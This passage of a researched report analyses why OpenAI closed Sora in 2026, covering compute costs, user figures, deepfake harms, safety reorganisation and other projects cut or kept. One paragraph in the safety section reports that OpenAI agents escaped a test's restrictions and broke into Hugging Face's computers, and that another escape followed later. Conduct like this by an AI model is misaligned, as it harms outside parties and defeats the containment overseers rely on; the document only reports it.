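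Sora's position in the market made that investment harder to justify. Industry sources told Field the model had fallen behind its competitors. At about the time of the closure, Sora 2 Pro, the most advanced version, ranked nineteenth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of text-to-video models, well behind models from Google, xAI and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kling. Trevor Harries-Jones, a board member of the Render Network Foundation, whose platform lets creators compare AI video models, told Field there "wasn't anything that they were winning". He thought that because users could easily switch models, a product had to be the best at something to attract many of them. He said he was guessing at OpenAI's reasons. But if he was right about Sora's position, OpenAI would have had to keep paying for new models and could not have saved money by leaving the old one in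 place.

Outside observers added two motives that OpenAI did not give, a planned sale of shares and legal risk. Fortune linked the closure to an effort to control spending before a possible stock market listing later in the year, and Field described a company trying to reassure sceptical investors. Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI's executives began to examine Sora more critically as budgets tightened before the listing. Their unnamed source said Sora was losing about a million dollars a day. This motive is hard to separate from the shortage of compute, because investors would want OpenAI to use its chips where they earned the most, and the company had reason to do that whether or not it sold shares.

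The case that OpenAI closed Sora because of legal risk is weaker. Axios wrote that the closure eliminated "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" before the listing. It did reduce the number of new videos that could lead to complaints, but it did not cancel claims over old ones, and the API stayed open for another six months. OpenAI had also been testing Sora for business customers until shortly before the announcement, and was close to licensing characters from one of the most protective copyright owners in the world. A company trying mainly to escape copyright claims would have had less reason to leave at that point. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, also concluded from the Journal's investigation that OpenAI wanted the chips. Michael Traube, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, pointed to business reasons too, including Sora's limited potential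 and OpenAI's concentration on productivity tools, in comments summarised in the firm's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*.

The shortage of compute is therefore the best-supported explanation. OpenAI gave this reason publicly, and sources speaking separately to Reuters, the Journal and The Information described the same pressure inside the company. The shortage does not fully explain why OpenAI chose Sora, since every product uses chips. Sora was vulnerable because it used a great many chips, earned little and was losing users, and OpenAI would have needed an expensive new model to make it competitive again.

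### Misuse, and the people left with the consequences

Sora let anyone make convincing video by typing a sentence, and complaints followed quickly. AP reported that advocacy groups, academics and other experts warned of nonconsensual images and realistic deepfakes (synthetic videos of real people doing or saying things they never did). Such content circulated among many harmless or silly clips, which made it harder to notice. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* described lifelike videos of people shoplifting and committing other crimes that never happened.

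Users could make Martin Luther King Jr. say he had a dream about almost anything, such as a new season of the video game *Fortnite* or a change to Sora's content rules, until OpenAI removed his likeness. Altman, unlike King, had agreed to let others use his face, and he did not seem to mind the results, some of which were violent or disturbing. But someone scrolling through the feed could not easily tell who had agreed to appear.

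OpenAI's protections covered some people better than others. The cameo controls helped living people who had recorded themselves for the app, and Altman had promised similar controls to the owners of characters. Anyone else whose face or voice appeared, including the dead, depended on OpenAI's filters and its response to reports. Viewers deceived by a faked crime had no such controls.

When OpenAI showed employees the app in late September 2025, days before releasing it, several worried about letting the public generate videos of this kind even with safeguards, according to Jin and Toonkel. Others thought that a social app built to hold people's attention would damage OpenAI's reputation.

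In the guide of 23 March, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to "strengthen Sora's guardrails", and it introduced stricter rules for videos featuring children and teenagers. The next day it announced that it was closing Sora.

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI and deepfakes, told Field that he was not sorry to lose a tool for making "AI slop", but was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because their products had harmed people. He argued that in six months Sora had made it normal for people to doubt what they saw, whether light comedy or footage of the conflict in Iran, and that the consequences would continue even if the app was gone.

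The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, republished extracts from Field's article under a headline about civil society's criticism of a "lack of redress". "Redress" was the centre's word. In the remarks Field quoted, Gregory described lasting damage and a lack of money, investment and will to deal with it, but he didn't call for compensation or any other specific remedy. The closure arrangements do support the centre's point. On its help page, OpenAI told account holders how to export their videos, what would happen to their data and how to use their credits, but the page has no instructions for someone who appears in another person's video and wants it removed.

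The export option may have made such a removal harder. A person who had lent their likeness could delete a video within the Sora app, but not a copy that someone had already downloaded. OpenAI probably increased the number of these copies by encouraging all users to save their work. Deleting the company's own files later would protect people from further use of that data, but it could also destroy records that a victim might need to identify who made a video. OpenAI could hardly have avoided the problem completely, because users had been able to share clips elsewhere since the launch. But it could have offered a way to report harmful videos after the closure, or kept the relevant records for longer.

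Field's article includes no reply from OpenAI to Gregory, and neither the farewell post nor Wood's statement mentions people harmed by Sora. Gregory's charge that only business reasons produce change is too broad to describe Sora's whole history, since OpenAI restricted the use of King's likeness and promised new controls over characters after protests. Those protests came from estates, a union and copyright owners, who had lawyers or public influence that an unknown person in a faked shoplifting video did not have. Gregory's explanation of the closure itself is consistent with everything OpenAI said about it.

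### Safety and security change hands

At the meeting on 24 March, Altman also told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. Chen took over safety, which covers how the models behave and what harm they might do, and Brockman took over security, which covers protecting the company and its systems.

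OpenAI made the two announcements together, and both were somewhat connected to the shortage of compute. Closing Sora would free chips the company already had, and Altman wanted more time to obtain new ones. But The Information did not report that either decision led to the other. Chen was not taking over a dispute about deepfakes, and nobody in these accounts attributes the end of Sora to the safety teams.

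The details of the safety arrangement changed in July, when Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems group since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years. This can bring safety staff closer to the people building the models, but the executive who has to judge whether a model is safe may also be responsible for getting it finished.

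A dispute followed in August over the preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI said that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Chen was still answering publicly for safety at the end of September. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped the restrictions of a test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), Chen told MIT Technology Review that this and several other incidents were accidents that happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models in May and June. He said that OpenAI had abandoned the flawed testing procedures and now monitored all training runs. On the day of the interview,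 however, OpenAI disclosed another escape, the first since it had introduced its preventive measures.

Six months after the March meeting, Chen was still the senior executive responsible for safety, and Glaese was in charge of the safety teams. It is less certain whether Brockman was still responsible for security. Stan's account of the July memo concerns the safety teams and does not indicate whether he had kept or lost that role.

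## What Sora cost, earned and drew in users

A shortage of compute is the best-supported reason for closing Sora, but little public evidence shows how much compute the product used. OpenAI has never published what Sora cost or earned, and it released user numbers only in the app's first weeks. Reporters most often put its daily cost at either $1 million or $15 million, figures that came from different people about five months apart. The running costs of other video models and the number of people who used Sora help in judging between these estimates.

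### Why a video takes so much computation

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, measured several openly available video models and worked out in detail where one of them, Wan 2.1, spends its computation. Like Sora, Wan is a diffusion transformer that works on patches of a video. The number of patches is

(1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

where T is the number of frames and H and W are the height and width in pixels. Wan's default clip has 81 frames of 720 by 1,280 pixels and lasts a little over five seconds, so it has about 76,000 patches. That makes nearly six billion pairs of patches for each layer of the model to compare. Wan then goes through the whole clip 50 times. At each step it runs twice, once with the user's prompt and once without, so that it can strengthen the prompt's effect.

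Computation therefore rises faster than a video's length or resolution. Doubling a clip's length takes about four times the computation, and doubling both its height and its width takes about sixteen times. Doubling the number of steps only doubles the computation. Delavande and colleagues tested the rule for length by generating clips of 4 to 100 frames, and their predictions of energy use were off by 6.6 per cent on average.

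A language model needs much less computation at each step than a video model, because it generates one token at a time and stores its work on earlier tokens instead of reprocessing the whole reply. The chip spends much of its time fetching the model from memory, and one fetch can serve many users. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran up to 512 conversations at once on one Nvidia B200 chip and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its level with smaller batches. Batching saves little energy for video, because a single clip already keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.

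Chung and colleagues measured an average of 184 joules for a chat reply, 4,625 joules for an answer that required long reasoning, and between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules for a video, depending on the model. If energy is a fair guide to chip time, one clip from the most demanding video model used as much capacity as about 6,300 chat replies or 250 reasoning answers. A clip from the least demanding model used as much as about 140 chat replies, or fewer than six reasoning answers. Coding agents do a lot of reasoning, so the difference between video and OpenAI's preferred products was smaller than it looks when video is compared with ordinary chat.

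These measurements cannot show what Sora cost, because video models vary so much. In tests by Delavande and colleagues, the LTX-Video model made a low-resolution five-second clip in under ten seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. The larger version of Wan took about 31 minutes to make a sharper clip of similar length. OpenAI has not published Sora 2's size or the number of steps it used.

### Daily users, monthly users and downloads

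The Wall Street Journal's audience figures came from Similarweb, which estimated that Sora had about a million users worldwide soon after launch and fewer than 500,000 in the following months. The Journal did not specify whether these were daily or monthly users. Kotaku and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* both give the figures as daily. Spencer Dailey's *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store* also describes Similarweb's million as daily users and dates it to November 2025, when OpenAI released the Android app and began to relax the invitation rule.

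Sensor Tower, another firm that estimates app use, put Sora's audience at about 6 million monthly users in December and 5 million in March. These numbers are compatible with Similarweb's daily figures because a monthly count includes anyone who opened the app even once. With 500,000 users a day and 5 million a month, the average user would have opened Sora on three days out of thirty. This result is rough because the two firms use different methods, but it suggests that most of the remaining users opened the app only occasionally, which could also explain why daily use halved while monthly use fell by only a sixth.

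In an interview on 10 October 2025, when the app was ten days old, OpenAI's Bill Peebles said it was approaching 2 million weekly users, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch* (2025).

Downloads are the least direct measure, since they show how many people tried the app, not how many kept using it. The estimates come from the analytics firm Appfigures. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reports 2.5 million for October, 3.2 million for November, 2.2 million for December and 1.2 million for January. iAfrica, using later data, reports 3.3 million for November and 1.1 million for February.

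| Measure | Producer | Higher figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | Similarweb | About 1 million, November 2025 | Under 500,000, following months |
| Monthly users | Sensor Tower | 6 million, December 2025 | 5 million, March 2026 |
| Monthly downloads | Appfigures | 3.3 million, November 2025 | 1.1 million, February 2026 |

Appfigures' numbers are not exact either. Sherwood News reported 1.5 million iPhone downloads and about 1.7 million Android downloads for December, a million more in total than Neowin did. By Sherwood's figures, downloads barely fell until January. In both sets of figures, they fell by more than half within two months, though some drop is normal once launch publicity ends. The loss of daily users is stronger evidence of a problem. Sora had been downloaded almost 11 million times by the end of February, but its daily users numbered less than 5% of that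 total.

OpenAI's managers looked instead at how many users made videos. Peebles said in the October interview that 70 per cent did, far more than on any older social network. In early February, after months of falling downloads, Fidji Simo said on a podcast that Sora was "really nailing creation", according to Alex Heath's newsletter *Sources* (2026). But every new video used compute. On TikTok most people only watch, and showing an existing video to another viewer costs very little. Many Sora videos had tiny audiences, so OpenAI often paid the full cost of generating a clip for a few friends to watch.

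### One million dollars a day, or fifteen

Forbes published the higher estimate in the autumn of 2025. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, told the magazine that a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI roughly $1.30. Forbes estimated that the app might be costing about $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, but neither this estimate nor Mathivanan's came from OpenAI.

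The price of $1.30 per clip is plausible. *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026) gives a processing time of about 40 minutes on one chip, which implies just under $2 an hour for the chip. The larger version of Wan took 31 minutes to make a silent clip about half as long. If computation rises with the square of the length, that model would take a little under two hours to make a ten-second clip. Delavande and colleagues mention two known techniques that could together cut this to just under an hour: reusing some intermediate results and doing the arithmetic less precisely. Forty minutes is therefore reasonable for a large model that its developer has made more efficient. If Sora 2 was closer to LTX-Video, the $1.30 figure is far too high.

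On 30 October, around the time of the Forbes estimate, Peebles announced that people could now buy extra videos and wrote that the economics of Sora were "currently completely unsustainable". His remark confirms that the app was losing money heavily, but he gave no amount. At the time, OpenAI allowed 30 free videos a day, or 100 for users of the Pro model, according to *Sora now lets you pay extra to make more AI videos*. At $1.30 a clip, a user who made all 30 free videos would have cost OpenAI $39 a day. A Pro subscriber who made 100 standard clips would have cost $130, so two such days would have cost more than the $200 monthly fee. OpenAI expected to reduce the free allowance later.

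The lower estimate is the daily loss that one unnamed source described to Jin and Toonkel. Many outlets repeated the number, all relying on that source. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* describes it as the app's cost, but a loss is cost minus revenue. Jin and Toonkel did not say whether the loss included staff, moderation and the training of new models, or only the chips that made users' videos.

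At $1.30 a clip, $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or 1.5 for each of 500,000 daily users. At the same rate, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips, or 11.5 per user at the peak of one million daily users and 23 per user after the audience had halved.

An average of one or two clips a day fits an app where some people made several and others only watched. An average of 11.5 was possible under the limits of October 2025, but typical users would have had to behave like enthusiasts. By the time Sora closed, it was probably impossible for free users, who could make about five ten-second videos a day according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. If all 500,000 daily users had made five, the cost would have been $3.25 million a day. Subscribers could make longer videos, up to 25 seconds on the Pro plan, which cost more than $1.30 each, and developers made videos through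 the API. But subscribers and developers would have had to account for most of the computation to bring the total near $15 million.

OpenAI's overall costs are another reason to doubt the higher figure. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4 billion on inference for all its models from August to December 2025, or about $26 million a day. At $15 million a day, Sora would have accounted for more than half of that, while ChatGPT was serving hundreds of millions of people. TechSpot, reporting on leaked accounts, put OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue at $7.5 billion. Cost of revenue normally covers the cost of delivering a product, although a company may record the cost of serving free users elsewhere. At the same daily rate, Sora would have cost about $1.4 billion between its launch and the end of the year, almost a fifth of the annual total.

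The lower estimate is therefore much more consistent with ordinary use, but the calculation does not prove it, because it depends on the figure of $1.30 per clip. If a clip cost 40 cents, for example, a million dollars would pay for five clips per user, so everyone would have had to use the whole free allowance. The two estimates also describe different periods, and Sora may well have lost more than a million dollars a day in November, when it had twice as many users. But Asplund still put Sora's daily cost at $15 million in April 2026, after the audience had shrunk.

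OpenAI announced the closure 175 days after launching the app. Over that time, a constant loss of $1 million a day would total $175 million, and a loss of $15 million a day would total $2.6 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays the Financial Times's report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. A loss of $1 million a day would equal about one per cent of that spending, so closing Sora could do little by itself to make OpenAI profitable.

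### What Sora earned

Appfigures estimated that people spent about $2.1 million on in-app purchases over the Sora app's lifetime. These purchases were credits for generating more videos, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App Following Six Months of Controversy*. If the Journal's source was right, the $2.1 million would have covered about two days of losses. Spending peaked at $540,000 in December and fell to $367,000 in January, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. January's total was about $12,000 a day.

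OpenAI sold the credits at $4 for ten extra videos, or 40 cents each before Apple took its commission. If Mathivanan's estimate was right, OpenAI lost at least 90 cents on every clip it sold this way. The low price is weak evidence that a clip cost OpenAI less than he thought, because companies often charge less than their costs while they are trying to build an audience.

*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* argues that comparing $2.1 million with the total cost makes Sora look worse than it was, because most of its revenue came through ChatGPT subscriptions. Plus and Pro subscribers got longer or sharper videos along with ChatGPT, Codex and other products, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many of them subscribed for video. To cover a cost of a million dollars a day, Sora would have had to attract or keep about 1.5 million Plus subscribers at $20 a month, or 150,000 Pro subscribers at $200. The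 larger number was only 3 per cent of OpenAI's paying consumers in February. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but OpenAI also abandoned video inside ChatGPT, which it would have been less likely to do if it had expected many subscribers to leave.

Sora's API also brought in revenue, which Altman said in the October interview was growing faster than any previous model's had at launch. He gave no amount, and a new product can grow quickly from almost nothing. The app carried no advertisements, which Altman said was only because it was ten days old. Peebles called a way for creators to earn money a "top priority". Advertising works best with a large audience that returns often, and Sora lost much of its daily audience before OpenAI introduced any ads.

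### What else the chips could do

Sora's opportunity cost was the value of the best alternative use of its chips. The day after the announcement, Heath wrote that the chips making video clips were not running Codex or OpenAI's products for businesses. Altman made a similar argument in April, saying that OpenAI needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies (Business Today, 2026).

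By the estimates above, 770,000 clips a day at 40 minutes of chip time each would occupy roughly 21,000 chips around the clock. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models brought in $6 billion in the last five months of 2025 on $4 billion of inference compute, or $1.50 for every dollar of compute. If Sora's chips could have earned the same return on other work, $1 million of compute a day would have brought in $1.5 million. Sora's in-app purchases in January brought in little more than one cent for each dollar it was reportedly losing.

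OpenAI could gain this much only if it had customers waiting, because an idle chip earns nothing and the $1.50 average includes subscribers who pay every month and use little. But Codex was growing quickly that spring, and OpenAI also needed chips for Spud. The company could not end the shortage immediately by buying more capacity. In October, according to TBPN Digest, Altman had named electricity as the main constraint because ten gigawatts of power was difficult to obtain within a year. When a company cannot add capacity quickly, using a chip for one product costs it the income that chip could have earned on another, which may be much higher than the chip's rental price.

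OpenAI could have kept Sora and charged more. But to earn $1.50 for each dollar of compute, it would have had to sell a clip for about $1.95, nearly five times the price of its credits, and users could easily have switched to a competitor's video model. It could also have ended free videos and kept a small service for professionals. That would have freed most of the chips, but OpenAI would still have had to pay for a new model.

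The opportunity-cost argument therefore holds even at the lower estimate of Sora's losses, if Codex and business customers could use the chips. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips it moved, and the estimate of 21,000 excludes any that the Sora team used for research and training.

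## March to May 2026: the other projects cut, folded in or kept

OpenAI wanted Sora's chips for other work, but most of the other projects it cut in spring 2026 probably used far less compute. On 24 March, the day it announced the end of Sora, it also scaled back purchases inside ChatGPT. The Financial Times reported the next day that OpenAI had shelved a planned "adult mode". In April, OpenAI broke up its science group. It gave a different reason each time. It also kept some projects that had little to do with coding or business customers, including a hardware device, and it bought a talk show.

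### Adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would hold sexually explicit conversations with adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to release this adult mode in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March it delayed the release again to work on more urgent things, Android Authority reported. Later that month an OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the feature was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI set no new date and said it wanted to do long-term research on how explicit chats and emotional attachments affect people before deciding. People inside the company had already debated scrapping the feature, so a release may have been less likely than "on hold" implied.

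The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account of the objections. Some employees could not see what an erotic chatbot had to do with building AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI's advisers warned that users could become unhealthily attached to it, and one said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, including one from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California. In a document for investors the same week, OpenAI listed these lawsuits among the main risks to its business. Two people familiar with the matter said some investors had asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

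OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

OpenAI also had to keep children out. It planned to estimate users' ages with software instead of checking identity documents, but the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time in internal tests. Mistaking a child for an adult is the more serious error because the child can then get explicit material, whereas an adult mistaken for a child only loses access to a feature. The reported error rate does not separate the two mistakes, so it does not indicate how many children would have got through. Treating every doubtful case as a child would have let in fewer children but shut out more adults.

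The Next Web thought the investors' objection may have been decisive. The technical problems explain why OpenAI kept missing its dates, but it could have set another date if it had expected to solve them soon. OpenAI's stated reason, the need for research on emotional attachment, is closest to what its advisers had told it. A shortage of chips is the least likely explanation, because text conversations need much less computation than video.

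### Purchases inside ChatGPT

OpenAI changed its plans for Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods without leaving a ChatGPT conversation, less than six months after launching it. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says the first version did not give merchants enough flexibility, so they would be able to use their own checkout pages while the company concentrated on helping people decide what to buy.

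In the new version, a shopper describes a product or uploads a picture of something similar, and ChatGPT shows products side by side with their prices, reviews and features. The shopper then pays the merchant. On Shopify stores this happens on the merchant's own site, which can open in a browser window inside ChatGPT. Merchants supply the product information through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that OpenAI had also used for Instant Checkout. They typically send a full catalogue once a day and update it through an API in between. TechInformed reports that prices in ChatGPT can still lag behind the merchant's. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and several other large American retailers had joined by the announcement.

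OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Under Instant Checkout, merchants already charged the card and shipped the goods, but they could not offer customers their usual shopping experience. By contrast, Walmart's new app inside ChatGPT lets shoppers link their Walmart accounts, use the loyalty programme and pay through Walmart's own system. But OpenAI did not disclose how many people had used Instant Checkout, so weak sales may also have contributed.

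OpenAI scaled back purchases in ChatGPT but did not end them. It mainly gave up designing the checkout itself. TechInformed found that OpenAI's developer documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, and the Walmart app kept much of the buying process within ChatGPT.

Two sets of retail figures support the change. The software company Adobe found that traffic from AI services to retailers' websites rose by 693 per cent in the 2025 holiday season from a year earlier. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, found that visitors from services such as ChatGPT were nine times as likely to buy as visitors from social media. Both companies measured activity on the retailers' own sites, and their results suggest that ChatGPT could be useful to merchants without handling the sale. The figures do not show how OpenAI would profit. It had charged merchants a small fee on each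 Instant Checkout order, and in March it did not say whether it would earn anything when a customer paid elsewhere. It also maintained that its product results were not advertisements.

### OpenAI for Science and the April departures

OpenAI for Science lasted seven and a half months. Its head, Kevin Weil, announced on 17 April that he was leaving that day, "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams". OpenAI confirmed to WIRED that it was closing Prism, a web app for scientists that it had launched in January. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*, the roughly ten people who worked on Prism would join Thibault Sottiaux's Codex team and build its functions into the Codex desktop app. Other members of the science group went to product, research and infrastructure teams. A spokesperson said the changes were part of an effort to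 unify OpenAI's business and product strategy.

The Next Web later wrote that OpenAI had "halted" OpenAI for Science. This is accurate for the group but misleading about the research. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for the life sciences, at almost the same time as Weil's departure. (WIRED dates the release to the same Friday and The Next Web to the day before.) The spokesperson also told WIRED that OpenAI remained committed to speeding up scientific discovery. Weil had promised "the next great scientific instrument", but OpenAI no longer had a team whose main job was to make a separate product for scientists. It now expected them to use an application for programmers.

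Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced his departure the same day. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* quotes him calling the work "the honour and adventure of a lifetime" and crediting Sora with prompting "a huge amount of investment in video across the industry". Weil, who had joined in June 2024, called his time at the company "a mind-expanding two years".

The third person to leave was Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for enterprise applications. In three years he had helped release ChatGPT and the API, and his applied engineering team had grown from about 40 people into a major part of the company. He told colleagues he wanted to spend time with his family. Narayanan worked on products for businesses, which OpenAI was expanding, so his departure is poor evidence about the cuts. WIRED treated his exit as unrelated to Weil's.

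Peebles ran Sora and Weil ran the science project, as WIRED, The Next Web (in April) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported. The Next Web's article on the May reorganisation mistakenly calls Weil the head of Sora.

Peebles and Weil both left soon after OpenAI dismantled the projects they ran, and Weil mentioned the breakup of his when he announced his exit. Peebles's published remarks do not criticise the decision to close Sora. Senior people had also been leaving OpenAI frequently before the cuts, and The Next Web counted at least 12 such departures in 2025.

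### What OpenAI kept

On the day of the Sora and shopping announcements, Axios reported that OpenAI was still testing ads beside conversations in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, and suggested that the aim was to impress potential investors. *OpenAI Drops 'Side Projects' to Go All-In on Coding and Enterprise* (Editor J, 2026) had claimed, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving its advertising tools, the Pulse assistant and a medical agent. But Simo had not announced which projects would go, and the ad tests continued. Altman had delayed advertising, Pulse and health agents in December, and the article may have confused that delay with a new decision. There is no good evidence that OpenAI shelved Pulse or a medical agent in March.

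OpenAI also had ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect data from fitness apps, wearable devices and electronic medical records to the chatbot. Health was already one of the most popular subjects people asked ChatGPT about, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). Neither WIRED nor The Next Web included ChatGPT Health in its account of the spring cuts, which suggests OpenAI kept it, but this evidence is weaker than the direct report about advertising.

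OpenAI's video researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robots, as the company had promised when it closed Sora, but without either of the project's best-known leaders. Tim Brooks, who had led Sora before Peebles, had already left for Google DeepMind and later moved to Meta. OpenAI also kept its web browser, Atlas, through the spring but closed it later in the year.

The most expensive project to survive was the hardware device that OpenAI was developing with Jony Ive, whose start-up io it had bought in 2025. OpenAI had aimed to ship the device by the end of 2026. But in February it told a court that customers would not receive it before the end of February 2027, and that it had not made any packaging or marketing materials, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). The filing came in a trademark case brought by iyO, an audio company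 that objected to the name "io". OpenAI told the court it would not use that name for its hardware.

A statement to a court is better evidence than a leak because judges can penalize companies that mislead them. OpenAI may have wanted to show that no launch was close, since that would make iyO's complaint less urgent, but its later plans were consistent with the filing.

Descriptions of the device have changed. In February MacRumors relayed leaks about a pocket-sized object without a screen. By July Bloomberg's sources were describing a screenless smart speaker for the home. According to their account, relayed in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the speaker would play media, control appliances, respond to messages and answer questions through ChatGPT. It would use personal information such as the owner's emails to become more proactive, and parts of it would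 move by themselves to make it seem alive. OpenAI may have changed the design, or the leaks may concern different products, since Altman has spoken of a family of devices. In August *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (TechSpot, 2026) added the shape and a price of more than $300, details that again came from Bloomberg, not OpenAI.

OpenAI's first hardware device survived the cuts, but its release now depends partly on a court. In early July Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees who had joined it. Apple alleges that OpenAI asked job applicants from Apple about secret projects and told them to bring prototypes to interviews. Apple also requested an injunction, which could bar OpenAI from releasing hardware if the court grants it (MacRumors, 2026). OpenAI replied that the request was based on false information and was unnecessary because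 it neither had nor wanted Apple's trade secrets. *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, published soon after Apple sued, that OpenAI still planned to show the device in 2026 and sell it in 2027.

### The purchase of TBPN

On 2 April, nine days after it announced the end of Sora, OpenAI bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, an online talk show that airs live for about three hours every weekday. The entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays had started it in late 2024 to compete with television channels such as CNBC. The Next Web (2026) reports that the show averaged about 70,000 viewers an episode and earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025. TBPN had 11 employees and said it was profitable. The Wall Street Journal expected TBPN's revenue to exceed $30 million in 2026. OpenAI did not disclose the price.

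Reuters' *OpenAI acquires technology talk show TBPN in surprise move* (2026) describes the deal as surprising because OpenAI had just given up Sora to concentrate on coding tools. Axios mentioned the purchase next to Simo's remark about "side quests". Simo had announced the purchase, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reports that she acknowledged it was unusual.

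She gave her reasons in a memo that OpenAI (2026) published. She wrote that the "standard communications playbook" did not suit a company responsible for such a large technological change, and that OpenAI had a duty to help create a place for constructive discussion of AI. In her view, TBPN had already built one, so OpenAI preferred to support it rather than start its own. She also wanted the team's help with marketing.

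OpenAI promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, but the show would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Hays described the sale as a move "from commentary to real impact" on how people around the world understand AI. The hosts may keep control of individual programmes, but they now work for one of the companies they cover, which bought the show to help with its communications.

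OpenAI's purchase of TBPN contradicts a strict policy of focus. It is weak evidence against the narrower policy of saving chips and engineers for coding and business products, because a talk show needs hardly any of either. Two weeks after buying the show, OpenAI closed Prism, which had a team of about the same size. Prism's staff could work on Codex, whereas TBPN's hosts were useful to OpenAI mainly as broadcasters. The purchase also fits a company that was preparing to sell shares and wanted influence over how people in technology and finance discussed it.

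### What separated the projects

| Project | Date | Outcome | OpenAI's reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora app, website and API | 24 March | Discontinued, in stages | Focus and demand for compute | Company statement |
| Purchases inside ChatGPT | 24 March | Scaled back | Too little flexibility for merchants | Company statement |
| Adult mode | 25 March | Shelved | Research needed on its effects | Company's confirmation to the press |
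| Prism | 17 April | Folded into Codex | Unified product strategy | Company's confirmation to the press |
| OpenAI for Science | 17 April | Staff moved to other teams | Unified product strategy | Weil's post; company's confirmation |
| Video research | 24 March | Kept, redirected to robotics | Automating physical work | Company statement |
| Advertising tests | March | Kept | None reported | Press report |
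| ChatGPT Health | Spring | Apparently kept | None reported | No report of a cut |
| Hardware device | February to August | Kept, due in 2027 | None reported for the delay | Court filing; press reports |
| TBPN | 2 April | Bought | Better public discussion of AI | Company statement |

Compute use explains why OpenAI ended Sora, but not most of the other decisions. Adult mode and a checkout button needed few chips by comparison, while a speaker that people talk to throughout the day will require more inference with each unit sold.

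Revenue explains why OpenAI kept the advertising tests and, according to the investors, why it could do without adult mode. It does not explain the decisions about the device, which had earned nothing and could not earn anything before 2027, or Instant Checkout, which already brought in fees.

Legal risk counted against adult mode, but OpenAI still connected a chatbot to people's medical records while families were suing over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done. The company's preferred products include agents that act on a user's behalf, and Axios pointed out that these will raise unsettled questions of liability.

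Fit with agents explains why Prism ended as a separate product, since Codex could take over its functions. It does not explain why OpenAI retreated from buying things for users, which is an obvious job for an agent, or why it kept advertising, which has no such connection with agents.

It is likely that OpenAI made several separate decisions within a few weeks, under pressure from investors and a shortage of chips, and that the phrase "side quests" made them look like a single policy. A looser rule does fit the decisions better. OpenAI tended to cut projects that took chips or engineers from coding and business products, or that threatened its reputation for little money, and to keep those that might bring in a lot of money, including one on which it had already spent billions. But almost any set of business decisions could be made to fit a rule like that, and the shopping change still fits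 it poorly, since OpenAI attributed that change to what merchants needed.

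## 15 May 2026: one product organisation under Greg Brockman

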